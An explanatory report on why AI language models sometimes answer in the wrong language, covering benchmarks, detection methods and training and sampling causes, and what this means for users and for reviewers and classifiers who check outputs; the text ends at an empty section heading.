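# Which Language an AI Model Answers In, and What That Means for Monitoring and User Safety

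## What is an output language, and who has to read the output?

The output language of an AI model is the language, or mix of languages, in which it writes its visible answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude usually answer in the language of the question, but not always. A person who asks a question in Arabic may get a fluent answer in English, an Arabic answer with a few English lines in the middle, or an Arabic answer with one stray English word. This can be a small annoyance, or it can leave the person with an answer they cannot use at all. It also matters to the companies behind these systems, which check answers for dangerous content with software and human staff, neither of which handles every language equally well.

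*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this error "language confusion", meaning that the model writes in a language that the user did not ask for and that does not suit the context. The paper uses the Arabic case to distinguish three levels. In full-response confusion, the entire answer is in the wrong language. In line-level confusion, only some lines are. In word-level confusion, single words or short phrases from another language appear in text that is otherwise in the right language.

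The transcripts they published contain examples of all three levels. Meta's Llama 3 70B received a request in Japanese for a short article on rowing exercise and wrote the article in English. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, began a Chinese answer about the household uses of oil and switched to German halfway through a sentence on frying. Command R, from the company Cohere, wrote Korean teaching material on digital citizenship and put the English word "would" between two Korean words. The intruding language need not be English. In one case, a Spanish word started normally and ended in two Chinese characters. Developers have long since replaced these models, but *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) still scores confusion at the same three levels, by token, by line and by whole response.

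### When mixing languages is normal

Multilingual people often switch languages within a conversation to suit a topic or a listener, or because the right word exists in only one of their languages. Linguists call this code-switching. Using two languages in one conversation is therefore not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. For example, a Japanese writer can correctly use the English abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence.

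Many people on Curaçao and Aruba use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, spelled Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 university students there hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. The chatbot was instructed to reply entirely in the language of the student's latest message. One student wrote in Papiamentu that hot dogs and cheese pastechi, a filled pastry, were the favorites, and the chatbot answered in Spanish. The student then changed language too, writing "Speak Papiamentu!" in English, but only the chatbot's change was an error.

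The students mostly switched languages between messages, and only 1.6% to 3.2% of their messages contained more than one language. Bush and colleagues warn that a system that identifies the user's language once and keeps to it for the whole session will also make mistakes, because it treats an ordinary change of language as noise. Whether an output language is right therefore depends on what the reader expects at that moment, so the text of the answer alone is not enough to judge it.

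### How a model arrives at a language

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which in a multilingual model covers many languages. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text. The output language is the language of the resulting text, and no separate step in this procedure sets it.

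Two settings, temperature and nucleus sampling, affect which token is picked. Temperature (T) divides every score before the scores are converted to probabilities, so a token v with score z(v) gets a probability proportional to exp(z(v)/T). Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the leading token. Nucleus sampling then keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold p. In a toy example from Marchisio and colleagues, with p at 0.75, the leading token has a 42% chance at temperature 1.0 and a 66% chance at 0.5. At 0.3 it is the only candidate left.

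A model can produce a word in the wrong language through ordinary random sampling. In one transcript, Command R was partway through a Chinese answer when the sampler drew the English word "called", the third most probable candidate at 22%. Sometimes, though, the wrong-language token is the most probable one. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on text chosen to provoke the error. Where a token from another language was among the candidates, it was the most probable one 57% of the time, so a sampler that always picked the most probable token would still have gone wrong. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three in 99% of cases.

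Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute the scores through a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through dozens of layers in turn. Each layer combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions and adds the result back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The model converts the vector into scores for tokens only after the last layer, so the middle of the network contains no words that anyone could simply read off. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vectors there still resemble English more than other languages.

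Training determines what the layers compute. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and for most of the best-known models, most of that text is English. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers; preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers raters preferred; and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. English tends to dominate here as well. When Marchisio and colleagues assembled an instruction-tuning dataset that was meant to be multilingual, 90% of it was still English because they could not find enough examples in other languages.

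### Languages with much text and languages with little

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training and evaluating models. Bush and colleagues use a well-known ranking that sorts languages into six classes, from 0 (least data) to 5 (most), by counting Wikipedia articles and entries in catalogs of language data. English and Spanish are in class 5, Dutch is in class 4, and Papiamentu is in class 1. Papiamentu is a Creole with an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 speakers, and the two islands' separate spellings divide the little text that exists.

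Models do worse in Yoruba and Swahili even though each has tens of millions of speakers. *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, reports each model's scores on a broad knowledge test as a percentage of its score in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 98% in Spanish, 91% in Swahili and 80% in Yoruba, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 reached only 53% in Yoruba. Newer models have replaced both. This gap is a separate problem from language confusion, and fixing one can expose the other. A model that now answers in Yoruba instead of English may give a worse answer than it would have given in English.

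Little text also makes a language hard to detect. Language identification is the automatic labeling of a text by language, usually with a small, fast classifier, most commonly fastText. Marchisio and colleagues applied fastText only to stretches of more than four words because its labels are less precise on shorter ones, so they could not use it to find a single stray word. Some tools also don't cover every language. The popular tool langid.py has no label for Papiamentu. GlotLID covers more than 1,600 languages, including Papiamentu, but it does not distinguish the two spellings or directly indicate that a message mixes languages. Bush and colleagues instead labeled messages with a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and corrected the labels by hand. A company that wants to know which language its chatbot is using with customers on Curaçao would have the same problems.

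### Implicit and explicit requests

A user can request an output language implicitly, by writing in that language, or explicitly, by naming it. A question in Turkish is an implicit request for an answer in Turkish, while an English prompt that ends with "Reply in Turkish" is an explicit one. Implicit requests are by far the more common in ordinary use. Explicit requests serve people who need text in a language other than the one they are writing in, perhaps one they cannot read.

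Implicit requests are harder to interpret when the prompt contains two languages. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that only 45, about 13%, stated the language of the reply. Many of those were requests for translation. In the rest, the user relied on the model to infer the language from clues that people read without effort. An English sentence with a couple of Korean nouns should get an English answer, because English supplies the grammar (linguists call it the matrix language). If someone pastes in an English passage and asks in Korean whether an AI wrote it, the answer should be in Korean, but if they ask in Korean for the passage to be polished, the result should stay in English.

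To check that these expectations are real, Oh and colleagues asked six native speakers which language they would expect and how much a mismatch would bother them. For more than 90% of the prompts, the raters said a mismatch would at least make them feel they had to name the language next time, and in the worst cases they would discard the answer and ask again. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least two raters agreed, so the benchmark leaves out cases where people's expectations differ. Five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, often picked the wrong language on these prompts but did nearly perfectly when the prompt named the language. So they could write both languages well enough to comply, but had trouble inferring which one to use. Their errors leaned toward Korean, which shows that models don't always fall back on English.

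The explicit request may also come from an operator, a business that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic advises operators to name the reply language there, although Claude can infer it from the conversation. The operator and the user may have legitimate but conflicting wishes. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives the example of an operator who asks for formal English only and a user who writes in French. The operator may have wanted English regardless of the user's language, or may have cared only about formality and not thought of French speakers. If nothing else in the instructions helps, the document suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. It also allows operators to stop users from changing the reply language. When such a product answers a French speaker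 in English, this is not language confusion, but the reply is just as hard for the user to read.

### Three readers

An answer can have three kinds of reader, and they may need different languages. The first is the user. The second is an automated classifier. Many services run a guard model, a separate program that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe and can block them. The third is a human reviewer who works for the developer, the operator or a contractor and reads a sample of conversations, or the ones the classifier flagged.

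It is hard to say how many users could manage with English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared the share of users in each country who mostly write to AI in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. The share of users is generally lower in Europe and the Americas, but higher in Africa and in Asia and Oceania. Users in Africa, Asia and Oceania may still know English well, since early adopters are probably better educated than their neighbors, but the gap suggests that they are a poor guide to later users. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that 95% of chatbot users in Italy write in Italian and 52% also use English, with English use at 56.5% among graduates and 38.2% among everyone else.

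People also choose English for reasons that have little to do with preference. Two thirds of the students Bush and colleagues surveyed named English as their language for AI, while 74% named the local Creole for talking with family. The researchers suspect that students expected the chatbot to work best in English. People who choose English can presumably read the reply, but someone who writes in Arabic has given no sign that they can read English. The language of the question is usually the best evidence a system has of what its user can read.

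Suppose the Arabic speaker asks how much fever medicine to give a small child. If the model answers in English, a classifier trained mostly on English examples is processing the kind of text it was trained on, and a reviewer who reads English can check the dose, but the parent may not be able to follow it. If the model answers in Arabic, the parent can read the dose, whether or not it is correct, but the classifier may be less reliable and the reviewer may need a translation or a colleague who knows Arabic. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can be in a different language from the answer, which may help the reviewer without helping the parent. An Arabic answer can also contain a single English word. If that word is the unit of the dose, the parent misses the most important part of the answer, and a tool that identifies language line by line will still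 label the text as Arabic.

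## How is output in the wrong language measured, and how common is it?

A line-by-line check can miss a single word in the wrong language, so a test of output language has to check lines and words separately. The Language Confusion Benchmark (Marchisio et al., 2024) does this, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers 15 languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Indonesian. For the 2,600 same-language prompts, such as a Chinese question about how to clean chopsticks, the model should reply in the language of the prompt. The 4,500 cross-language prompts are in English and ask for a reply in another language, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish". Marchisio and colleagues left out prompts that call for code, a list or a one-word answer,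 because language identification is unreliable on such text. They also left out questions about topics such as American presidents and brands, because a correct answer in Japanese might well contain English names.

The first check splits each reply at its line breaks and runs fastText on every line of more than four words. If fastText assigns any line to an unexpected language, the whole reply fails. The second check looks for stray words in the replies that passed the first. Because fastText is no help with single words, this check searches only for English words from a dictionary. It covers only Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, where Latin letters are easy to spot. It ignores capitalized dictionary entries, because they are often names or acronyms.

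Suppose that L of a model's N replies fail the line check, and W of the remaining ones fail the word check. The benchmark's three scores are then:

- Line-level pass rate (LPR) = (N − L) / N
- Word-level pass rate (WPR) = (N − L − W) / (N − L)
- Language confusion pass rate = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR), the harmonic mean of the other two

For example, suppose a model writes 200 replies in Korean. Thirty contain a line in the wrong language, so the line-level pass rate is 170/200, or 85%. Seventeen of the other 170 contain a stray English word, so the word-level pass rate is 153/170, or 90%. The harmonic mean of the two rates is about 87%, which is higher than the share of all replies that passed both checks (153/200, or 76.5%).

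The harmonic mean is useful when a model does very badly on one check. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one in flawless Arabic, its line-level pass rate is 1% and its word-level pass rate is 100%. The ordinary average would be about 50%, but the harmonic mean is 2%.

### Scores on the benchmark

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo passed the line check on 99.3% of the same-language prompts and 90.3% of the cross-language ones. Llama 3 70B Instruct passed on 46.0% and 30.3%, mainly because it tended to answer in English. On same-language prompts, it passed 98.3% of the time in Spanish, 8% in Chinese and never in Korean. Its word-level pass rate was still 93.0%, because that score counts only replies that pass the line check. A single line in the wrong language fails the whole reply, so Llama's cross-language pass rate was lower than its share of lines in the right language, which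 was 53.4%.

Every model did worse on the complex prompts that human annotators wrote for the benchmark. One of these asks for a list of the statistical methods in a text, five fill-in-the-blank questions and a 100-word summary, all in Turkish. Llama 3 passed on 16.3% of the complex prompts. GPT-4 Turbo passed on 77.7%, compared with over 96% of the simpler cross-language prompts. The complex prompts are much longer, with a median of 159 words, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts by length, so they concluded that complexity was the more likely cause.

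Later Llama models did far better. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its own models, gives Llama 3.3 70B a line-level pass rate of 91.3% on the cross-language prompts. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar improvement between two smaller versions. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, while Llama 3.1 8B had near-perfect line-level scores.

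The other leading models scored close to what GPT-4 Turbo had a year earlier. *Command A* reports 91.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 88.9% for GPT-4o. An updated Command R+ scored highest, at 95.5%. It is a model from Cohere, whose researchers also built the benchmark.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had their lowest scores in Indonesian, at 78.9% and 80.9%. Indonesian is so similar to Malay that fastText could mistake one for the other. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 reached 92.1% in Indonesian. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Alibaba's Qwen team declined to use the benchmark because some of its prompts call for natural mixing of languages and its detector sometimes mislabels text. If they are right, a model could earn a perfect score by avoiding English words that a good answer needs.

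Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, ran the benchmark on six small models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, and put four worked examples in each prompt. Models from the same family tended to fail in the same languages, but failures overlapped much less between families. The scores were also not consistently related to performance on other multilingual tasks, so a developer can't assume that a model with good general scores in Thai or Hindi will answer in those languages when it should.

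### Wrong-script characters in newer models

The Qwen team instead checked for characters from the wrong script. They had models translate sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose human translations contain no Latin letters. They counted any Latin, Chinese or Japanese character in a model's translation as an error. The table gives the share of translations with at least one such character for eight of the 14 chat models the paper lists.

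| Model | Replies with Chinese or Japanese characters | Replies with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-v3-0324 | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99% | 1.74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The Qwen team's own model did worst, and DeepSeek's newer version did worse than its older one. Small open models had even higher rates, with Latin letters in 8.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 12.1% of Qwen3-8B's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the assistants of late 2026 behave.

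The differences at the top of the table are small. The percentages rise in steps of about 0.035 points, which suggests that each model translated around 2,800 sentences. If so, Claude Sonnet 4's 0.35% would be about 10 faulty replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.50% about 14, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-235B's 5.07% would be more than 140 faulty replies.

A conference poster for *Language Confusion Gate* shows some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4 put the English word "with" into a Hebrew sentence. Qwen3-235B wrote the start of the Korean name for the North Atlantic in Chinese characters. GPT-5-Chat, translating from Chinese into Thai, left the Chinese word for "processing" in the Thai text.

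Papers from 2026 that propose remedies also report how often untreated models answer in the wrong language. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Of the untreated models' replies, 96.68% passed when English words didn't count as errors, but only 63.27% passed when they did. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, because the first rule passes replies written entirely in English and the second fails replies that contain ordinary technical terms in English.

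Llama 3.1 8B has near-perfect line-level scores, but even under the lenient rule, 14% of its replies to the benchmark's Korean prompts contained words from a language other than Korean or English. In one published example, the words were Ukrainian. Only 0.15% of the words in those replies were in the wrong language, too few for a check on whole lines to detect reliably. Choo and colleagues also report a "word pass rate", but it can't be compared with the benchmark's because theirs is a share of words and the benchmark's is a share of replies.

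*Language-Aware Token Boosting* also reports scores without any fix applied, for the older Llama 3 8B writing summaries. When the prompt didn't name a language, over 98% of the summaries that should have been in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Hindi or Arabic were in another language. Naming the language cut the rate to 27.3% for Korean, 9.1% for Chinese and 0.4% for Hindi. A single rate for Llama 3 8B is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the language.

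### Language Confusion Entropy

A pass rate treats a reply that drifts into one wrong language the same as a reply that drifts into five. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a measure that separates the two, which they call Language Confusion Entropy. They label every line or word of a model's output by language, mainly with a tool called Lingua, and calculate the share p(x) that is in each language x. They then sort the languages into expected and unexpected ones and compute:

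H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x) [over expected languages] − Σ p(x) log p(x) [over unexpected languages]

An expected language adds nothing to H when it makes up all of the text, and adds more as its share shrinks. Each unexpected language adds the usual entropy term, so H rises when the same amount of wrong-language text is spread over more languages. For example, if a model should write German but writes 80% of its lines in German and 20% in Spanish, H is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If that 20% is split evenly between Spanish and French, H is about 0.51.

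This can help with diagnosis, since a model that always falls back on English probably has a different fault from one that switches into many different languages. The word-level version can also detect words that the benchmark's search for English words would miss, such as a German word in a Russian reply. Line-level entropy adds little to the line-level pass rate for ranking models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.83 between the two, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. GPT-4 Turbo again had the least language confusion and Llama 3 70B the most.

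The measure also has problems. Readers can't tell from an entropy of 0.4 how many users received a reply they couldn't read. Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of the model's uncertainty, but they calculate it from the languages in the finished text, not from the probabilities the model assigned while writing. On cross-language prompts, they also count the language of the instruction as expected. If an instruction in English asks for German and the model replies in English, the whole reply therefore counts as being in an expected language, even though falling back on English is the most common failure.

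### Where the detectors go wrong

The four-word threshold for fastText, which Philippy and colleagues also use, excludes headings, labels and answers such as "5 ml, twice daily" from the language check. The benchmark is designed to avoid such short answers, but users often ask for them.

A script check can detect a single foreign character, but it can't separate languages that share an alphabet. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, 40.6% of Llama 3 8B's French summaries were in the wrong language according to fastText when the model had no language instruction. The paper's token-level check, which looks only at the script, put the error rate at 0.24%, because English and French both use Latin letters. Choo and colleagues inspected 10,937 words that their script-based detector had flagged and found only 9 false alarms. Their claim that it misses practically nothing holds only for foreign scripts.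 The detector also skips words that start with a capital letter, to avoid flagging names, so it would miss a German noun in a Korean reply. It could miss a Chinese word in a Japanese reply too, since the two languages share many characters.

Romanized writing causes the opposite problem. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, especially in chats, and would be happy with a reply in the same style. The Qwen team's rule would count such a reply as an error. The benchmark's dictionary search can also mistake romanized Hindi for English, because the Hindi words for "I" and "were" are commonly spelled "main" and "the". Marchisio and colleagues tested only standardized written languages, so their scores provide little evidence about these users.

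Loanwords and names are hard to judge because the right answer depends on custom. The Qwen team's use of human translations is sensible, but every test sentence then needs one, and another translator might have kept a name in Latin letters.

Answering in the wrong language can also make a model seem less accurate than it is. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant foreign-language sentence before factual questions. When that sentence was in Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 58% of its replies in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Scoring replies by exact match with the expected answer gave an error rate of 71%. The researchers then checked by hand 148 replies that had switched language, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were correct in meaning.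 Correcting for this lowered the error rate to 47%.

The benchmark also stops every reply at 100 tokens, so it can't detect a model that starts in Korean and drifts into English after that point. A model that splits Korean into smaller tokens produces less text within the limit, so it has fewer chances to fail. Models that give short answers have the same advantage. The benchmark also doesn't include longer conversations or prompts that mix languages, although the OLA benchmark has since covered the latter.

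### Why a rate below 1% still matters

Even at Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 0.35%, a service that wrote 100 million replies a day in similar languages would produce 350,000 faulty ones daily. A user who received ten replies a day would see one about once a month.

The rate per reply may well be higher in practice, because the Qwen team tested single sentences and assistants often write longer replies. At GPT-5-Chat's rate of 0.67%, a 20-sentence answer would contain stray Latin letters about 13% of the time if every sentence had the same, independent risk. This estimate is rough, because translation may cause more errors than ordinary writing, since the model has just read the same content in another language, and errors may cluster in a few answers.

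Rare errors are also easy to miss. If a model makes a mistake in 0.5% of its replies, a test with 100 prompts in a language has a 61% chance of finding none. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate, a human reviewer who read 200 random replies would have about an even chance of never seeing the problem.

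## Why do models fall back on English or drift into another language?

Researchers have traced these errors to a model's training, to random token sampling and to cues in the prompt. The errors differ with the cause. A model trained mostly on English examples may write whole replies in English, while random sampling can put one English word into an otherwise Korean sentence.

### English in the training data

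Base models, which have only been through pretraining, mostly keep to the language of the prompt, even though most of the text in a typical model's pretraining is English. Marchisio and colleagues compared four base models with the chat models built from them, using same-language prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The table gives the average line-level pass rates.

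| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Llama's tendency to answer in English therefore arose after pretraining, while Cohere's post-training had the opposite effect on the Command models. The base models' scores are less impressive than they look, because a reply in the right language could pass without answering the question. Base models have not yet learned to answer requests, and Command R's base version often translated the question instead.

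To test whether English examples cause the problem, the researchers tuned the base version of Command R on two datasets, one entirely in English and one with 10% of its examples in other languages. English-only instruction tuning lowered the line-level pass rate on same-language prompts from 86.2% to 77.8%, and English-only preference tuning lowered it further to 74.3%. Instruction tuning the base model on the mixed dataset raised the rate to 98.3%. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference in data very probably caused the difference in pass rates.

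English-heavy tuning may not fully explain Llama's results. Llama 3 70B Instruct had a pass rate of only 46.0% on the benchmark's same-language prompts, compared with 74.3% for Command R even after two rounds of English-only tuning. Marchisio and colleagues think English-heavy tuning is the likely reason for Llama's scores, but they did not retrain Llama to check.

The English examples also helped with cross-language prompts. English-only instruction tuning raised the pass rate of Command R's base version on these prompts from 1.1% to 78.3%. "Reply in French" is an instruction in English, so the model had to learn to follow English instructions before it could obey this one. Adding other languages to the data made almost no difference (78.2%). The same English examples therefore taught the model to answer in the language a user names, but weakened its tendency to match the user's language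 when the user doesn't name one.

Training data can also push a model away from English. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text helped researchers find the training data responsible. The faulty examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs learns to sometimes answer English questions in another language, such as Russian, much as Llama apparently learned to answer Korean questions in English.

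### How a wrong-language word gets through

A model that strongly prefers the right language can still write a word in the wrong one, because a sampler picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model is partway through a Korean sentence. The right next token has a probability of 0.60, an English token has 0.25, and fifteen other tokens have 0.01 each. The temperature is 1 and the nucleus threshold p is 0.75. The right token alone doesn't reach the threshold, so the sampler adds the English one, which brings the total to 0.85. It then chooses between the two in proportion to their probabilities, so it picks the English token 0.25/0.85, or about 29%, of the time.

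Lowering the temperature to 0.3 makes the right token more likely. Dividing the scores by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Before rescaling, the right token gets 0.60^3.33, or about 0.182, and the English one gets 0.25^3.33, or about 0.010. After rescaling, the right token has about 95% of the probability. That is above the threshold, so the sampler cuts off the English token and everything below it. With these numbers, a temperature of 0.7 would be just low enough to do this.

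Lowering the temperature backfires when the English token is more probable than the Korean one. If their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.3 makes the model almost certain to choose English. The wrong language is often the more probable one in some models, as the earlier figure of 57% for Qwen3-8B suggests. Command R also made mistakes when Marchisio and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which always selects the most probable token. Its word-level pass rate was 97.2% at that setting, 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1.0. Between 0 and 1.0, the rate fell from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese but only from 97.6% to 95.9% in Arabic.

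The sampler is most likely to pick a wrong token when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. A standard measure of this spread is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Marchisio and colleagues had Command R write 100 tokens in response to each of 15 Chinese prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, and found English in five of the replies. Across the 1,500 tokens, the model switched to English at nine points, which they call confusion points. Entropy averaged 1.23 at these points and 0.36 elsewhere, and the sampler had an average of 3.6 tokens to choose from, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

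Overall uncertainty was no higher in replies that contained English than in replies that didn't. The uncertainty was confined to a few positions. The study examined only nine confusion points from one model, and it doesn't establish what caused the uncertainty. Marchisio and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some non-English tokens are too rare in pretraining for the model to learn to give them enough probability, so English tokens can be chosen instead.

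Even a small risk per token adds up over a long reply. If every token has the same independent risk r of being in the wrong language, a reply of n tokens has a probability of 1 − (1 − r)^n of containing at least one wrong-language token. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, that is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 39% for 5,000. To keep the probability below 1% for a 1,000-token reply, the developer would need to reduce the risk per token to about 1 in 100,000.

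Real errors are not independent. Each new token depends on the text so far, so one English word makes more English more likely. Nine switches in 1,500 tokens is a rate of 0.6%, at which the formula predicts English in 45% of 100-token replies. The actual share was 33%, because some replies contained several switches, though with only 15 replies, chance could explain this difference. In three of the cases from the Chinese prompts, the confusion affected at least a whole line.

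If a single token can switch the rest of a reply into the wrong language, correcting that token should prevent much of the confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* tested this by intervening only at the points where the language switches, and confusion fell substantially across languages. This is stronger evidence than the entropy measurements, which show only that uncertainty and switching occur together.

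### Why tokens from common languages start ahead

Training also affects sampling through the size of the vectors that stand for tokens in the output layer. To score token i, a model multiplies its final internal vector h by the token's own vector e(i). The score can be written as

score(i) = |h| × |e(i)| × cos(h, e(i))

where |h| and |e(i)| are the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. The length of h is the same for every candidate, so a token can get a high score because its vector fits the context or because its vector is long. Suppose that an English and a Thai token fit equally well and the Thai one scores 20. If the English vector is 10% longer, it scores 22, and at temperature 1 it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

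*Language Confusion Gate* examined what share of each language group's tokens are among the 5% with the longest vectors. If length had nothing to do with language, the share would be about 5% for every group. In Qwen3-8B, it was 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% for tokens in Latin letters and 0.14% for tokens in all other scripts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 4.4%, 6.0% and 1.3%. The paper calls the last group "low-resource", but it includes well-documented languages such as Russian and Korean.

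When the researchers divided each token's score by the length of its vector at one confusion point in Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. They acknowledge that length explains only some errors. It can't explain why a model mixes English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors, or why it mixes two languages whose vectors are mostly short.

### Other languages in the prompt

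Where a user names the reply language in a prompt can affect whether the model uses it. Command R passed the line check about 85% of the time when the request was a separate sentence at the start or end of the prompt, such as "Reply in Turkish". When the request was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean", it passed 69% of the time.

Text in another language can also cause a model to reply in the wrong language, even when it would otherwise use the right one. When Marchisio and colleagues added one worked example in a language other than the user's to same-language prompts for Command R, the model's pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. The example was meant to clarify the task, but its language apparently influenced the reply.

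Chatbots create the same situation when they search the web or a company's files and paste what they find into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) translated three sets of questions and their supporting passages into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, worked examples and instructions in one language, told the model to answer in it, and changed only the language of the passages. In one test with Chinese questions, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese when the passages were in Chinese, but only 68.4% when the passages were in English.

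Most wrong-language answers from both models in the study, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were in English, whatever the language of the passages, so the models were not simply copying the passages' language. Li and colleagues attribute this to how common English is in pretraining, but they did not vary the pretraining data. The effect may also be less dramatic than it sounds, because they put 55% to 74% of the wrong-language answers down to differences in how the model spelled or transliterated names. Some of these answers may be little more than a name in English letters.

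In the study by Marwah and colleagues, a Hindi sentence telling the model to ignore that sentence led Llama 3.1 8B to answer 58% of English questions in Devanagari script. Four other small models got the same prompts and used Devanagari in at most 1.2% of their answers. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, divides text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1 8B, so tokenization can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 3B never used Devanagari, but the Hindi sentence raised the share of questions on which it said it didn't know the answer from 35% to 73%.

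### Korean and English in the same question

The most detailed study of mixed-language prompts is the OLA benchmark by Oh and colleagues. For the simpler half of the benchmark, GPT-4o took questions in English or Korean and replaced some of the noun phrases with equivalents from the other language, leaving the grammar unchanged. For example, one English question asks why people do a warm-up set before the main exercise, with "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean, and should be answered in English. After native speakers checked the results, 258 prompts with English grammar and 279 with Korean grammar remained.

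The complex half pairs an instruction in one language with a passage in the other, so the expected language of the answer depends on whether the user wants the passage explained or edited. Each instruction appears with several passages, sometimes before the passage and sometimes after it, for a total of 1,110 prompts.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 from LG and OLMo 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI. All five date from 2025 or earlier. fastText labeled the language of each sentence, and a reply passed if most of its sentences were in the expected language, so a stray word or borrowed term didn't count against it. Even with this lenient scoring, pass rates ranged only from 60.9% to 85.8% on the simple prompts and from 57.9% to 68.0% on the complex ones. When the prompt named the language, all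 five models performed nearly perfectly.

Nearly all the failures on the simple prompts came when the answer should have been in English. When Korean supplied the grammar, the models answered in Korean 97% to 100% of the time. Oh and colleagues then built similar prompts with Chinese and Indonesian words in English questions. The table shows the share of replies in English, which was the expected language in every case.

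| Model | English with Korean words | English with Chinese words | English with Indonesian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The Korean figures are two to four points higher elsewhere in the paper, but the pattern is the same. The Chinese and Indonesian columns are also less certain, because native speakers did not confirm which language they would expect.

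These failures are too frequent to be explained by chance in sampling. GPT-5.1 answered more than nine in ten of the English questions containing Chinese words in the wrong language, so the wrong language must usually have been the model's most probable output. Replies to English questions containing Korean words also tended to be in the wrong language from the first sentence, and they almost never switched back.

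### Which cues the models followed

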